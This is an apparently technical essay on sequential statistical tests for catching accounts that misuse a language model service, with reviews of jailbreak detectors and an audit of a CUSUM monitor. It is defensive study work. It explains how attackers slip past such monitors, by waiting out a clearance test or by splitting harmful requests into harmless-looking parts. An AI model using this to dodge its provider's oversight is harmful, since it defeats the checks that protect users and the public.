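In the running example, the test clears a new account if its first 77 requests are unflagged. This happens to 46% of benign accounts, but also to about 4.5% of misusing accounts, which make up nearly half of the 10% that the test misses. If a thief gets the password at request 5,000, the test will have ended long before. An attacker can also deliberately wait for clearance, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no choice of test prevents this if clearance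 is permanent.

Simply removing the lower boundary does not help much, because a benign account's total would keep falling, to about −162 after 10,000 requests. If the account then turned to misuse, its total would need an average of about 6,800 more requests to reach the upper boundary.

Another partial fix is truncation, which ends the test after a maximum number of requests. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) notes that Wald proposed it and that practitioners usually prefer truncated tests, because the plain SPRT has no upper limit on its length. The usual boundaries need almost no adjustment unless the limit is very tight. With a limit of 1,000 requests in the running example, at most about 3% of misusing accounts would still be undecided. The provider could send undecided accounts to a human reviewer, or let them go and accept a few more misses. Truncation also keeps old evidence from affecting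 an undecided account's score indefinitely, but it doesn't help with accounts the test has already cleared.

Restarting the test after a benign verdict can catch later misuse. When SPOT judged a machine to be normal, it reset the total to zero and began a new test, because criminals might take over the machine later. In the invented history above, if the classifier had missed request 60, a test restarted at request 77 would still have raised the alarm at request 160.

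The drawback is more false alarms, because a applies to each test separately. A benign account that sends 10,000 requests goes through about 70 tests, which raises its chance of a false alarm from about 0.01% to about 0.7%. That increase is serious for a provider with millions of customers.

Restarting also leaves some benign evidence in the total when misuse begins partway through a test. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) point out in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* that this can delay detection, which mattered to them because they needed to catch computers soon after infection by a worm (a program that spreads by itself). In the running example with restarts, an account that misuses the service from the start takes about 350 requests on average to set off an alarm, including cases where the test first clears it by mistake. If misuse begins at the worst point in a test, the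 average rises by only about 25 requests.

Schechter and colleagues avoid the delay by running the test backward from the latest observation, so that it can reach a decision before it gets to the older, benign evidence. This requires a new test for every observation, but they prove that the CUSUM rule gives the same alarms using a single running total that resets to zero whenever it would become negative.

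## CUSUM: detecting when a benign account turns to misuse

The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, keeps one running total for each account, G, which starts at zero. After each request, the provider adds that request's log-likelihood ratio (the step) and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

G = max(0, G + step).

The provider raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. E. S. Page published the rule in 1954 for factory inspection, where a machine can work well for months before something goes wrong. An account poses the same problem when a harmless customer turns to misuse or a thief gets the password.

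### A chain of short tests

CUSUM is a sequence of SPRTs, each with an upper boundary at h and a lower boundary at zero. Whenever an unflagged request would take G below zero, the current test ends in the account's favor and a new one starts, so an account can't build up credit through good behavior. In the running example, a benign account's G is at zero just over half the time and rarely gets far above it.

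Resetting G to zero has the same effect as testing every possible starting point at once, so the provider does not need to know when the misuse began. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that G equals the largest sum of steps from any past request to the latest one. After an alarm, the last request at which G was zero is the best estimate of when the misuse began, so a reviewer can start reading there.

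The invented account with ten flags in 160 requests shows how CUSUM differs from a single SPRT. G stays at zero until the first flag, at request 60, and reaches 10.98 at request 160, compared with 9.20 for the SPRT's total. If the classifier had missed request 60, the SPRT would have cleared the account, but G would have started rising at the next flag, at request 82, and reached 10.2 by request 160.

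### Average run length and detection delay

A chain of tests that never ends will raise a false alarm on any benign account that stays active long enough. The useful measure of false alarms is therefore the average run length, the expected number of requests before a benign account triggers one.

The argument behind Wald's boundaries gives a lower limit, because it shows that each test in the chain has at most an e^−h chance of raising a false alarm. It takes at least e^h tests on average to get one, and each test uses at least one request. Hence

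average run length ≥ e^h.

The expected delay comes from Wald's identity. G has to climb from zero to h, and it rises by the misusing account's average step per request, so

detection delay ≈ h / average step.

In the running example, a threshold of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, gives an average run length of at least a million requests. The misusing account's average step is 0.0252, so detection takes about 548 requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 250. About 27 of those 548 requests are misuse, and the classifier misses about 11 of them. An alarm requires at least 11 flags.

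As with the SPRT, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length raises h by 2.3 and the delay by about 91 requests.

Even when the average run length is a million requests, a false alarm can come at almost any point. The chance of one within the first n requests is at most n × e^−h. For a benign account that sends 10,000 requests, that is at most 1%, but if the provider has millions of such accounts, it could still mean falsely flagging tens of thousands of people.

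### How loose the guarantee is

In the running example, the true average run length is about 100 million requests, far above the bound of a million. Most tests in the chain end early, because each starts at zero and an unflagged first request ends it. Even a misusing account gets from zero to the alarm in only about 3% of tests. The bound leaves out this effect and the amount by which the last flag overshoots h.

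The gap is largest when each request carries little evidence. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates thresholds for detecting a change in the average of normally distributed data. For an average run length of 10,000, e^h had to be 1,574 when the change was one standard deviation, but only 49 when it was a tenth of a standard deviation.

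A provider that sets h by simulation instead of by the formula can therefore detect misuse sooner. In the running example, a threshold of about 9.2 gives an average run length of a million and cuts the delay from about 548 requests to about 350. But both thresholds assume that the benign flag rate is 1% and that flags are independent. The formula's higher threshold leaves a large margin for error, and I expect a provider that doubts its benign model to want some of that margin.

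CUSUM can also be used when scores are dependent. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a generalization by Lai in which each step is a log-likelihood ratio conditional on all earlier observations, and the e^h bound still holds. Repeated false flags on the same question then add almost nothing after the first, because a benign account that got the first was very likely to get the others. But those conditional probabilities are hard to estimate.

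### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible starting point of misuse. For example, a rule that always raises an alarm at request 500 would detect misuse almost immediately if it happened to begin at request 499. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case, which is the largest expected delay over every request at which misuse could begin and every history the account could have by then. The best rule has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with at least a given average run length.

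For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves G at zero when misuse begins, since G starts higher after any other history. The 548 requests are therefore the worst case, whether the customer turns to misuse at request 1 or request 100,000. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst case approaches the best possible one as the required run length grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every run length, provided that h is set to make the run length exactly the required one, not just at least that long.

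Critics consider the criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least favorable history. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over the histories while still assuming the worst starting point. The two measures are equal for CUSUM.

Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Moustakides later interpreted the two criteria as games against an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Under Lorden's criterion the adversary can see the observations, while under Pollak's the adversary knows only how well the test performs. Lorden's more pessimistic criterion is reasonable here because a user who gets a notice whenever a classifier flags a request, as users of Fable 5 did at launch, can see a good part of the observations. But the adversary in these games chooses only when to begin. The theorem doesn't cover one who also chooses how often to misuse the model, because it assumes that scores after the change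 follow a known distribution.

### Adding up the starting points

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. Its total, R, starts at zero and is just as easy to update:

R = (1 + R) × likelihood ratio of the new request.

The provider raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A, and the average run length is at least A. The sum makes better use of the evidence when many starting points are about equally plausible.

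Moustakides and colleagues compared the two rules with the average run length fixed at 10,000. The table gives the delay in the worst case and the delay for a distant change, which comes after the rule has raised many false alarms and been restarted after each one.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev-Roberts, distant change |
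|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

As theory predicts, CUSUM detects a change sooner in the worst case, while Shiryaev-Roberts is faster when the change comes long after monitoring begins, but the difference is large only for the smallest change. The misusing account in the running example has the same average step as a change of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the choice would hardly matter there. CUSUM is the better default because an account may be misusing the service from its first request. Shiryaev-Roberts would suit a very busy account that reviewers have already cleared several times, but with an average run length of a million requests, few accounts will make enough requests for that to happen.

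### Forgetting old requests

CUSUM uses every observation since G was last at zero. Other rules use less history, and the most extreme is the control chart that Walter Shewhart developed for factories before Page's work, which uses only the latest observation. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it is still popular because it is simple, but that it can be very slow to detect small changes. For an account, this means acting on a single request, which makes sense only if that request is strong enough evidence of misuse by itself.

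A window adds up the evidence from the last 100 or 1,000 requests, and a moving average does the same with weights. Both suit misuse that comes in bursts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may be wrong for temporary changes, when an alarm after the change has ended is too late to be useful. One example is a thief who uses a stolen account for one afternoon. For most misuse, a late alarm is still useful because the provider can review the account and ban it.

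In the running example, 100 requests from the misusing account contain only 2.5 units of evidence on average, give or take 2.7, so a 100-request window would seldom get near a safe threshold. The window would need to cover several hundred requests, about as many as CUSUM needs to reach a decision, and at that length it would lose much of its advantage for short bursts.

### When the misuse fraction is unknown

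The CUSUM in the running example assumes a misuse fraction of 5%. If the real fraction is 20%, which gives a flag rate of 12.8%, it still detects the misuse after about 92 requests, but a CUSUM designed for 20% would need only about 64.

With a generalized likelihood ratio, the provider doesn't have to guess the flag rate after misuse begins. For every possible starting point, the provider finds the flag rate that best fits the requests since then and uses it to calculate the evidence of misuse. Lorden proved that, as the required run length grows, this rule performs about as well as one set to the true rate from the start.

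Estimating the misuse rate from the data requires a higher threshold, because the best-fitting rate always makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Under Lorden's bound, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky give, the chance of a false alarm in each test grows by a factor of up to 1 + h/I, where I is the average step at the lowest misuse rate the provider wants to detect. If that rate is 5%, guaranteeing a run length of a million requires a threshold of about 20.5 instead of 13.8. The delay for the 20% account would then be about 95 requests, slightly longer than with the plain CUSUM that assumed the wrong fraction. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call the bound "usually overly pessimistic", so a threshold set by simulation would be lower and shorten the delay.

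A mixture is often the better choice. The provider calculates the likelihood ratio for each of a few plausible flag rates and averages the ratios. The threshold that guarantees a run length of a million stays at 13.8. With three equally weighted rates, the average is always at least a third of the ratio for the correct rate, so the provider loses at most log 3, or 1.1 units of evidence, by not knowing which rate is correct. If the list includes both of the rates above, the delay is about 69 requests for the 20% account and 592 for the 5% account.

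Both methods require the provider to keep each account's history, or at least a window of it, instead of the single number CUSUM stores, because the best-fitting rate and starting point can change with every request. The provider can avoid this by averaging several Shiryaev-Roberts totals, one for each candidate rate. Each total has its own simple update, and the average keeps the same run-length guarantee.

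These methods all come from one result of Lorden's, which applies to any test that has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm on a benign account. If a new copy of the test starts at every request, the first alarm from any copy comes after at least 1/α benign requests on average, and the expected delay in detecting misuse is no longer than with a single copy. A provider can therefore adapt a good test for new accounts to monitor old ones too.

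### SafeDream: CUSUM within a conversation

Two 2026 studies apply CUSUM to people's conversations with language models. Both cover single conversations of about four or five turns, not accounts, and their results differ greatly.

SafeDream, the detector by Yan and colleagues, subtracts a benign average from each score's log-odds and feeds the differences into Page's recursion. The scores come from the internal activations of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it reads the conversation so far. SafeDream raises an alarm if G reaches the threshold.

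If G is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream uses a small network to predict how the model's internal state would change over three more turns. It runs eight simulations with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight with messages drawn from benign conversations. The detector continues the CUSUM total through each simulation and raises an alarm if the totals end much higher in the attack simulations than in the benign ones. The idea is that further attack messages will raise the total sharply if the conversation is already close to a jailbreak.

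Yan and colleagues measured how many turns the alarm came before compliance, meaning the first answer that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. On three collections of attacks, the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before compliance on average, with false positives on 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised their first alarm after compliance on average. The best competing method, a version of Qwen retrained to refuse attacks, gave a shorter warning of 0.31 to 0.55 turns but had fewer false positives, at 4.2% to 5.9%.

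GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations on the same topics as the attacks, so that a detector could not succeed by recognizing the topic. This makes the test harder than ordinary traffic in one way, but the results provide little evidence of how often real customers would trigger alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 7.9% per conversation, a benign user with ten such conversations would have about a 56% chance of at least one alarm if the alarms were independent. The detector's output is better used as one piece of evidence about an account than as the sole basis for judging it.

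The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version of SafeDream | Attacks caught | False positives | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| With attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

Yan and colleagues credit CUSUM with suppressing false alarms and the simulated futures with the early warning. The first claim is fair but incomplete, because the version without CUSUM also caught more attacks and caught them sooner. Raising any detector's threshold has much the same effect, reducing false alarms but increasing misses. Showing that accumulation itself helps would require comparing the versions at the same false-positive rate.

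The table also shows that removing the simulated futures increased false positives, even though under the published rule they can only add alarms. The versions probably differ in their thresholds or training as well as in the part removed.

### Why a zero benign average matters

Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's theorem as a reason for using CUSUM, but the theorem does not cover their steps because those steps are not true log-likelihood ratios. SafeDream's average benign step is zero instead of negative, so G lacks the downward drift that makes false alarms so rare with true ratios.

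Without that pull, G wanders upward by chance, and the average run length grows roughly with the square of h instead of exponentially. Suppose the provider in the running example shifted every step so that the benign average was zero. At h = 13.8, the average run length would be roughly 10,000 requests instead of at least a million. Restoring it to a million would require a threshold of about 140, and detecting the misusing account would then take about 3,400 requests instead of 548.

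This matters little in a five-turn conversation, because G can't drift far in so few turns, but it would matter a lot if a provider used the same formula for accounts. The provider could fix the problem by subtracting more than the benign average or, better, by first converting the scores into log-likelihood ratios.

### An audit in which CUSUM failed

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested several jailbreak defenses, including a CUSUM monitor, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the monitor against decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, in 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model. Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak.

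The monitor raised an alarm on 306 of the successful jailbreaks (12.1%) and on 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), which the researchers call clean. Alarms were therefore slightly more common when the jailbreak had failed than when it had worked, so an alarm would lower the estimated chance of a successful jailbreak from 42% to 37%.

Alarm rates also did not rise with jailbreak rates from one model to another. Gemma 4 was jailbroken in 21.0% of its conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 26.8% of them. DeepSeek-R1 was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.7%.

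Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to an unmet assumption of CUSUM, that the average step is positive once an attack begins. If each part of the attack looks as innocent as an ordinary message, the scores have the same distribution as benign scores, so the average step is not positive and G keeps falling back to zero. Lowering the threshold then produces more alarms for all users without separating attackers from the rest.

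This is different from having weak evidence. In the running example, the misusing account's average step is tiny but positive, so its total will reach any threshold given enough requests. If the classifier flagged misuse only 1% of the time, the same rate as for benign requests, more requests would not help detect it.

An experiment with SafeDream supports this explanation. Yan and colleagues tried to distinguish attacks from benign conversations on the same topics. A network that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a network that could relate the turns to one another scored 0.908. The evidence was in how the turns fit together, so adding up separate verdicts on them could not have recovered it, and a monitor that reads the whole history has a better chance of finding it.

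Still, the audit is weak evidence against CUSUM itself. Four turns is very short for a rule designed for long sequences. In the running example, even four flags in a row would raise G only to 5.5. Pratap and colleagues tuned their threshold on separate data to a fixed limit on false alarms, but they do not report the limit, so we cannot tell how far the monitor missed it.

Pratap and colleagues also added the CUSUM rule to the monitor they adapted, because its published design did not specify how to accumulate evidence. They chose CUSUM as the rule with the strongest theoretical support. The original monitor, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, judges the conversation so far after every turn, and its designers reported a 93% success rate on their own collection of decomposition attacks. The 12.1% is a result for the adapted monitor with CUSUM, not for the original.

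The result also pools two quite different scorers. A keyword scorer, which decomposition attacks can easily avoid, handled half the conversations, and a language model handled the rest. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and the jailbreaks were evenly divided between the two, the language model would have caught about 24% of those it scored. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled figure could hide such a difference and call separate results the most important next measurement for this part of the study.

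The 15.1% is even harder to interpret. The researchers describe all 6,000 conversations as decomposition attacks, so the "clean" ones appear to be failed attacks rather than conversations with innocent users. An alarm on a failed attack is arguably correct, which makes the figure a poor guide to how often the monitor would flag a benign customer.

Pratap and colleagues inferred from the pattern of alarms that the premise had failed, but did not report the average step. A provider can measure that average directly by running its classifier on past accounts known to have been misusing the service and averaging the steps. If the average is not clearly above zero, the provider needs a better classifier before it chooses a value for h.

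## Keeping false alarms rare across millions of accounts

A tiny false-alarm probability per account can produce many false alarms across millions of accounts. Suppose a provider has 100 million benign accounts and 10,000 misusing ones. It runs the SPRT from the running example on all of them, and the test flags one in 10,000 benign accounts and 90% of the misusing ones. The provider gets 10,000 false alarms and 9,000 true ones, so only 47% of its alarms are correct.

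An account keeps producing evidence, unlike a single request, so a stricter limit on false alarms adds little delay. Cutting a to one in 100,000 leaves 1,000 false alarms and makes 90% of the alarms right. But the provider doesn't know how many misusing accounts it has. If there are 1,000 instead of 10,000, only 47% of the stricter test's alarms are right, and only 8% of the original test's.

CUSUM keeps testing each account indefinitely, so its false alarms arrive at a steady rate. If customers send a billion requests a day and the average run length is a million requests, the provider gets about 1,000 false alarms a day. If 10,000 accounts turn to misuse over a year, or about 27 a day, then 97% of alarms are false even if CUSUM catches all of those accounts. If the benign model is right, the true average run length is about 100 times longer, and the provider would get only ten false alarms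 a day.

### Why ordinary tests fail under repeated checking

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. It computes a p-value, the probability that a benign account would produce a record at least this suspicious, and rejects the benign explanation if the p-value is below, say, 5%. That limits the chance of flagging a benign account to 5% if the record is tested only once.

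Each further look at an account adds another chance of a false alarm. Because each look includes all the earlier requests, the overall false-alarm probability grows more slowly than it would with a fresh batch each month, but it still grows. With normally distributed data, ten equally spaced looks raise the false-alarm probability of a 5% test to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who watches the p-value continuously will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one. This happens because a random total keeps straying from its expected value, and its largest excursions, measured in standard deviations, grow extremely slowly but without limit, so they eventually pass any fixed cutoff.

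### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It is never negative, and its expected value for a benign account is at most one whenever the provider stops checking, even if the provider decides when to stop based on the scores so far.

The likelihood ratio is the standard example. In the running example, it starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 3.95 while each unflagged request multiplies it by 0.9605 / 0.99, or about 0.970. For a benign account, the expected multiplier is

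0.01 × 3.95 + 0.99 × (0.9605 / 0.99) = 1.

The average over all benign accounts therefore always stays at 1. Most accounts fall close to zero (the typical one is at about 0.0003 after 500 requests), but a few that happen to get many false flags rise high enough to keep the average at 1.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such processes as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes their whole fortune on every observation, at odds that are fair or worse if the benign model is true. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the model. The odds can also allow for a range of benign models. In one example, an event has a probability between 65% and 85%, and the bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the event happens and by 0.4 if it doesn't. The expected multiplier is highest at 85%, where it is 0.995,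 so the bet loses money on average throughout the range.

If the provider raises an alarm when an e-process reaches 1/a, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a, by Ville's inequality. To prove this, suppose the provider stops at the alarm, or at request N if there has been none. The expected value of the e-process at that point is at most 1. Its value is at least 1/a if there was an alarm and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least 1/a times the probability of an alarm by request N. That probability is therefore at most a. Since this holds for every N, it also holds for the account's whole lifetime.

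If a is one in 10,000, the test raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio reaches log 10,000, or 9.21. Wald's upper boundary for the same a was 9.105, so this is nearly the same test without the lower boundary.

The inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that a test will catch attackers. For example, a process that stays at 1 forever is a valid e-process, but it never flags an account. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) therefore treats validity and efficiency as separate properties, and shows that the likelihood ratio has both when the two models are right.

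The closest practical test of this approach is *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which monitors AI agents operating a computer. It looks for agents failing at their task, not for people misusing them, and no one in the test was trying to evade it. The test used 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent completed 290. One version of the monitor compares the agent's behavior with its behavior in successful runs and bets that it will look unusual. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it raised false alarms on 9.7% of successful runs. A CUSUM version, with a threshold chosen on held-out successful runs, raised them on 6.6% and caught 42.3% of failures. The betting version raised alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

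The 9.7% comes from only 28 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 13%. The result is consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it closely. Account monitoring also needs limits about a thousand times stricter. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000, a provider would need to test about 30,000 accounts known to be benign and get no false alarms. The guarantee also held only for the system the researchers had calibrated it on. The false-alarm rate tripled when they replaced the model that plans the agent's work.

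### What a lifetime guarantee costs

The plain likelihood ratio, like an SPRT without a lower boundary, is slow to detect misuse that follows a long benign history. CUSUM avoids this delay but lacks the lifetime guarantee.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe a compromise in which the provider divides its one unit of money among all possible starting points and bets each share from its starting point onward. For example, the share for request j can be 1/[j(j + 1)], since these shares add up to one. The total is still an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. Detecting misuse that begins at request j then requires an additional log [j(j + 1)] of evidence, because its share is small.

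The table shows roughly how many requests each rule needs to detect the misusing account in the running example. The first two rules have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm on a benign account. For CUSUM, the average number of requests before a false alarm on a benign account is at least a million.

| Misuse begins at request | Plain likelihood ratio | Divided among starting points | CUSUM |
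|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 390 | 548 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 910 | 548 |
| 10,000 | 6,800 | 1,100 | 548 |
| 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 1,460 | 548 |

Dividing the money makes late detection practical, and the provider needs to store only one total and the number of requests. But the delay still grows with the age of the account, and no rule with a lifetime guarantee can prevent that. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) states Lai's lower limit on the delay. As the required average run length grows, the worst-case delay of any rule is at least about the logarithm of the run length, divided by the average step. A lifetime guarantee makes the average run length infinite, because some benign accounts never set off an alarm, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit.

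A rule that always responds quickly must raise an alarm after some short run of suspicious requests, whenever that run occurs. A benign account has a small chance of producing such a run in any given week, so over enough weeks it will trigger a false alarm.

A lifetime guarantee therefore suits accounts with short histories or severe penalties for error, while CUSUM suits old accounts that someone might steal. A provider could use CUSUM to choose which accounts to send to a reviewer, and the stricter rule with the lifetime guarantee to decide on harsher measures.

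### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the e-process to provide the kind of guarantee CUSUM has. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence. For a benign account, its expected value whenever the provider stops is at most the expected number of requests so far, whereas an e-process's expected value is at most one, however long the account lasts.

If the provider raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches b, the average run length, which is the expected number of requests until a false alarm, is at least b. This is because the e-detector's value at the alarm is at least b, and the expected value is at most the expected number of requests.

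CUSUM (with e^G in place of G) and the Shiryaev-Roberts total are both e-detectors when their steps are true likelihood ratios. The proof also works if an e-process for each starting point replaces the likelihood ratio, so the provider doesn't need to know the exact distribution of benign scores or assume that scores are independent. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that no game's point difference exceeds 80 and that the team's average difference before any improvement is at most −1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their detector detects the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

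Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form when a provider can't simulate benign accounts well enough to set a threshold. Its total is never smaller than CUSUM's, so it reaches the same threshold at least as soon. In the running example, with a guaranteed run length of a million requests, it detects the misusing account after about 400 requests, compared with 548 for CUSUM. It is faster because it has a smaller safety margin. Its true average run length is between one and four million requests, compared with 100 million for CUSUM, so it has less protection if the benign model is wrong.

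A rule can have a long average run length and still wrongly accuse many accounts early. For example, a rule that accuses one new account in ten at its first request, and the rest only after 1.1 million requests, has an average run length of about a million. With 100 million customers, it would wrongly accuse ten million of them on their first day. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) proves that no e-detector can behave this way, because every e-detector shares CUSUM's limit on early false alarms, a chance of at most t/b within the first t requests. He also proves the converse that any rule is equivalent to some e-detector with threshold b if it keeps the false-alarm probability below the expected number of requests divided by b, however the provider decides when to stop.

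### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A review team may care more about what share of its cases are real than about the chance of falsely accusing a given customer. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. Keeping it at or below 10% means that, on average, at least nine alarms in ten are right.

The simplest way to limit the share of alarms that are false uses Bayes' rule. If one account in 10,000 is misusing the service, the starting log-odds are −9.2, and a log-likelihood ratio of 11.4 makes the probability of misuse 90%. A provider that raises an alarm only when an account reaches this probability can expect at most 10% of its alarms to be false. Halme and Koivunen report that one threshold on this probability, shared by all accounts, is enough to control the false discovery rate. But the 10% limit depends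 on the assumed share of misusing accounts. If only one account in 100,000 is actually misusing the service, an alarm at the same log-likelihood ratio has about a 47% chance of being right.

The e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule, or e-BH, doesn't need that share. The provider ranks the K accounts from highest to lowest by the current value of their e-processes. For a limit q, it finds the largest r such that the r-th highest value is at least K/(qr), and raises an alarm on the top r accounts.

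To see why the rule works, suppose it raises R alarms. Each account with an alarm has a value of at least K/(qR). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the share of alarms that are false, and 1/R is at most q/K times that account's value. A benign account's value averages at most one, so summing over all benign accounts gives an expected false share of at most q. This holds even if the accounts aren't independent, which matters when thousands of customers use the same app and get the same false flags.

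With 100 million accounts and a limit of 10%, a single misusing account needs a value of a billion, or 20.7 on a natural-log scale. If 9,000 accounts have strong evidence against them, the threshold falls to 11.6, close to the 11.4 from Bayes' rule. If only 900 do, the threshold is 13.9. The rule adapts to the amount of misuse, so the provider doesn't have to estimate it.

This adaptation can also hurt innocent customers. If 90,000 easily detected spam accounts appear, the threshold for everyone falls to 9.3, and a false discovery rate of 10% then allows about 10,000 wrongly accused customers. A provider should therefore run the rule separately for each kind of misuse, so that catching spammers doesn't lower the threshold for accusing someone of weapons misuse.

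E-BH with e-processes controls the false discovery rate whenever the provider stops to act, but it takes longer to detect misuse that starts later. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that switching to CUSUM can't remove these delays while keeping that control. If no account is misusing the service, any procedure with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm, and a provider that acts on the first alarm will be acting only on false ones. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%. Having no misusing accounts is unrealistic for spam, but it may be normal for attempts to build a biological weapon.

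One solution is to let the permitted error grow with time. The measure "error over patience" divides the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q over H requests per account, a provider applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors with q/H in place of q. In the running example, covering misuse that begins at any point in an account's first 10,000 requests raises the threshold for 9,000 alarms from 11.6 to 20.8. With CUSUM, detection then takes about 830 requests.

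Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, instead control the false discovery rate at each fixed time. They divide each Shiryaev-Roberts total by the time elapsed, which makes it a valid input for e-BH. Their method lets sensors join and leave, as accounts do when customers sign up or are banned. Dandapanthula and Ramdas do not cover permanent removal.

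Controlling false alarms at a fixed time suits a provider that reviews accounts every Monday, but not one that acts as soon as an alarm appears. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an older method with a fixed-time limit of 5% on 100 streams in which nothing changed. When they stopped at the first alarm, the method had raised a false alarm in 91% of runs. A Bayesian rule that assumed each stream had a 50% chance of changing raised one in 95% of runs, though it worked well on data that matched its assumption.

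They also measured how long each method takes to identify 80% of the streams that changed. All the methods in the table use Shiryaev-Roberts totals, and each run lasted 400 observations.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm when no stream changed | Delay with 10 changed streams | Delay with 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each stream | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |
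| E-BH, error over patience | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Same high threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |

Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 97% to 3% required 23 more observations when ten streams changed, and nine more when 50 did. That is a good tradeoff, but the data were simulated, with a known benign model and a change of half a standard deviation. The misusing account in the running example is harder to detect because its change is equivalent to only about 0.22 standard deviations, and a provider has a million times as many accounts as these experiments had streams.

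### Heavy users

A rule can treat heavy users unfairly by taking volume itself as evidence, or by testing them more often than others.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) provides an example of the first. Its system looks for customers who query a model thousands of times to train a copy of it. Each query's suspicion score starts at 0.20. It rises by 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens, by another 0.15 if it contains words such as "define" or "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the number of queries in the session grows. When the score is above 0.6, the system adds a sentence to its answers to lure the customer toward useless topics.

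These numbers determine when an innocent session triggers the system. No query can trigger it at the start, because the first three parts add up to only 0.50. If the defender assumes that an attacker can make 1,000 queries, a long query containing a suspicious word crosses the threshold from about the 143rd query. From about the 358th, either feature is enough, so almost any ordinary question can trigger the system. Dai and Dong define harm to benign users as the share of individual queries that trigger a lure, which is a poor measure of harm to a customer in a very long session. An irrelevant sentence is a minor nuisance, but the same score would not be a good basis for restricting an account.

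Likelihood ratios don't have this flaw, because each unflagged request counts in the customer's favor. But with a fixed CUSUM threshold, each request still adds a small chance of a false alarm. CURA has the same problem because its false-alarm limit applies to each run, so a developer whose agent completes 100 tasks could see about ten false alarms.

The provider can limit false alarms per request, per account-day or over an account's lifetime. If 100 million accounts send a billion requests a day in total, a limit of one false alarm per million requests and a limit of one per 100,000 account-days both allow up to 1,000 false alarms a day. The table uses the divided e-process to compare these two limits with a lifetime limit of one in 10,000, for a light user who sends two requests a day and a heavy user who sends 10,000. The delays are for accounts that match the running example and turn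 to misuse after a year.

| Limit on false alarms | Light user's risk in a year | Heavy user's risk in a year | Delay, light user | Delay, heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 0.07% | No useful limit | 548 requests (9 months) | 548 requests (1.3 hours) |
| Per day | 0.37% | 0.37% | 484 requests (8 months) | 822 requests (2 hours) |
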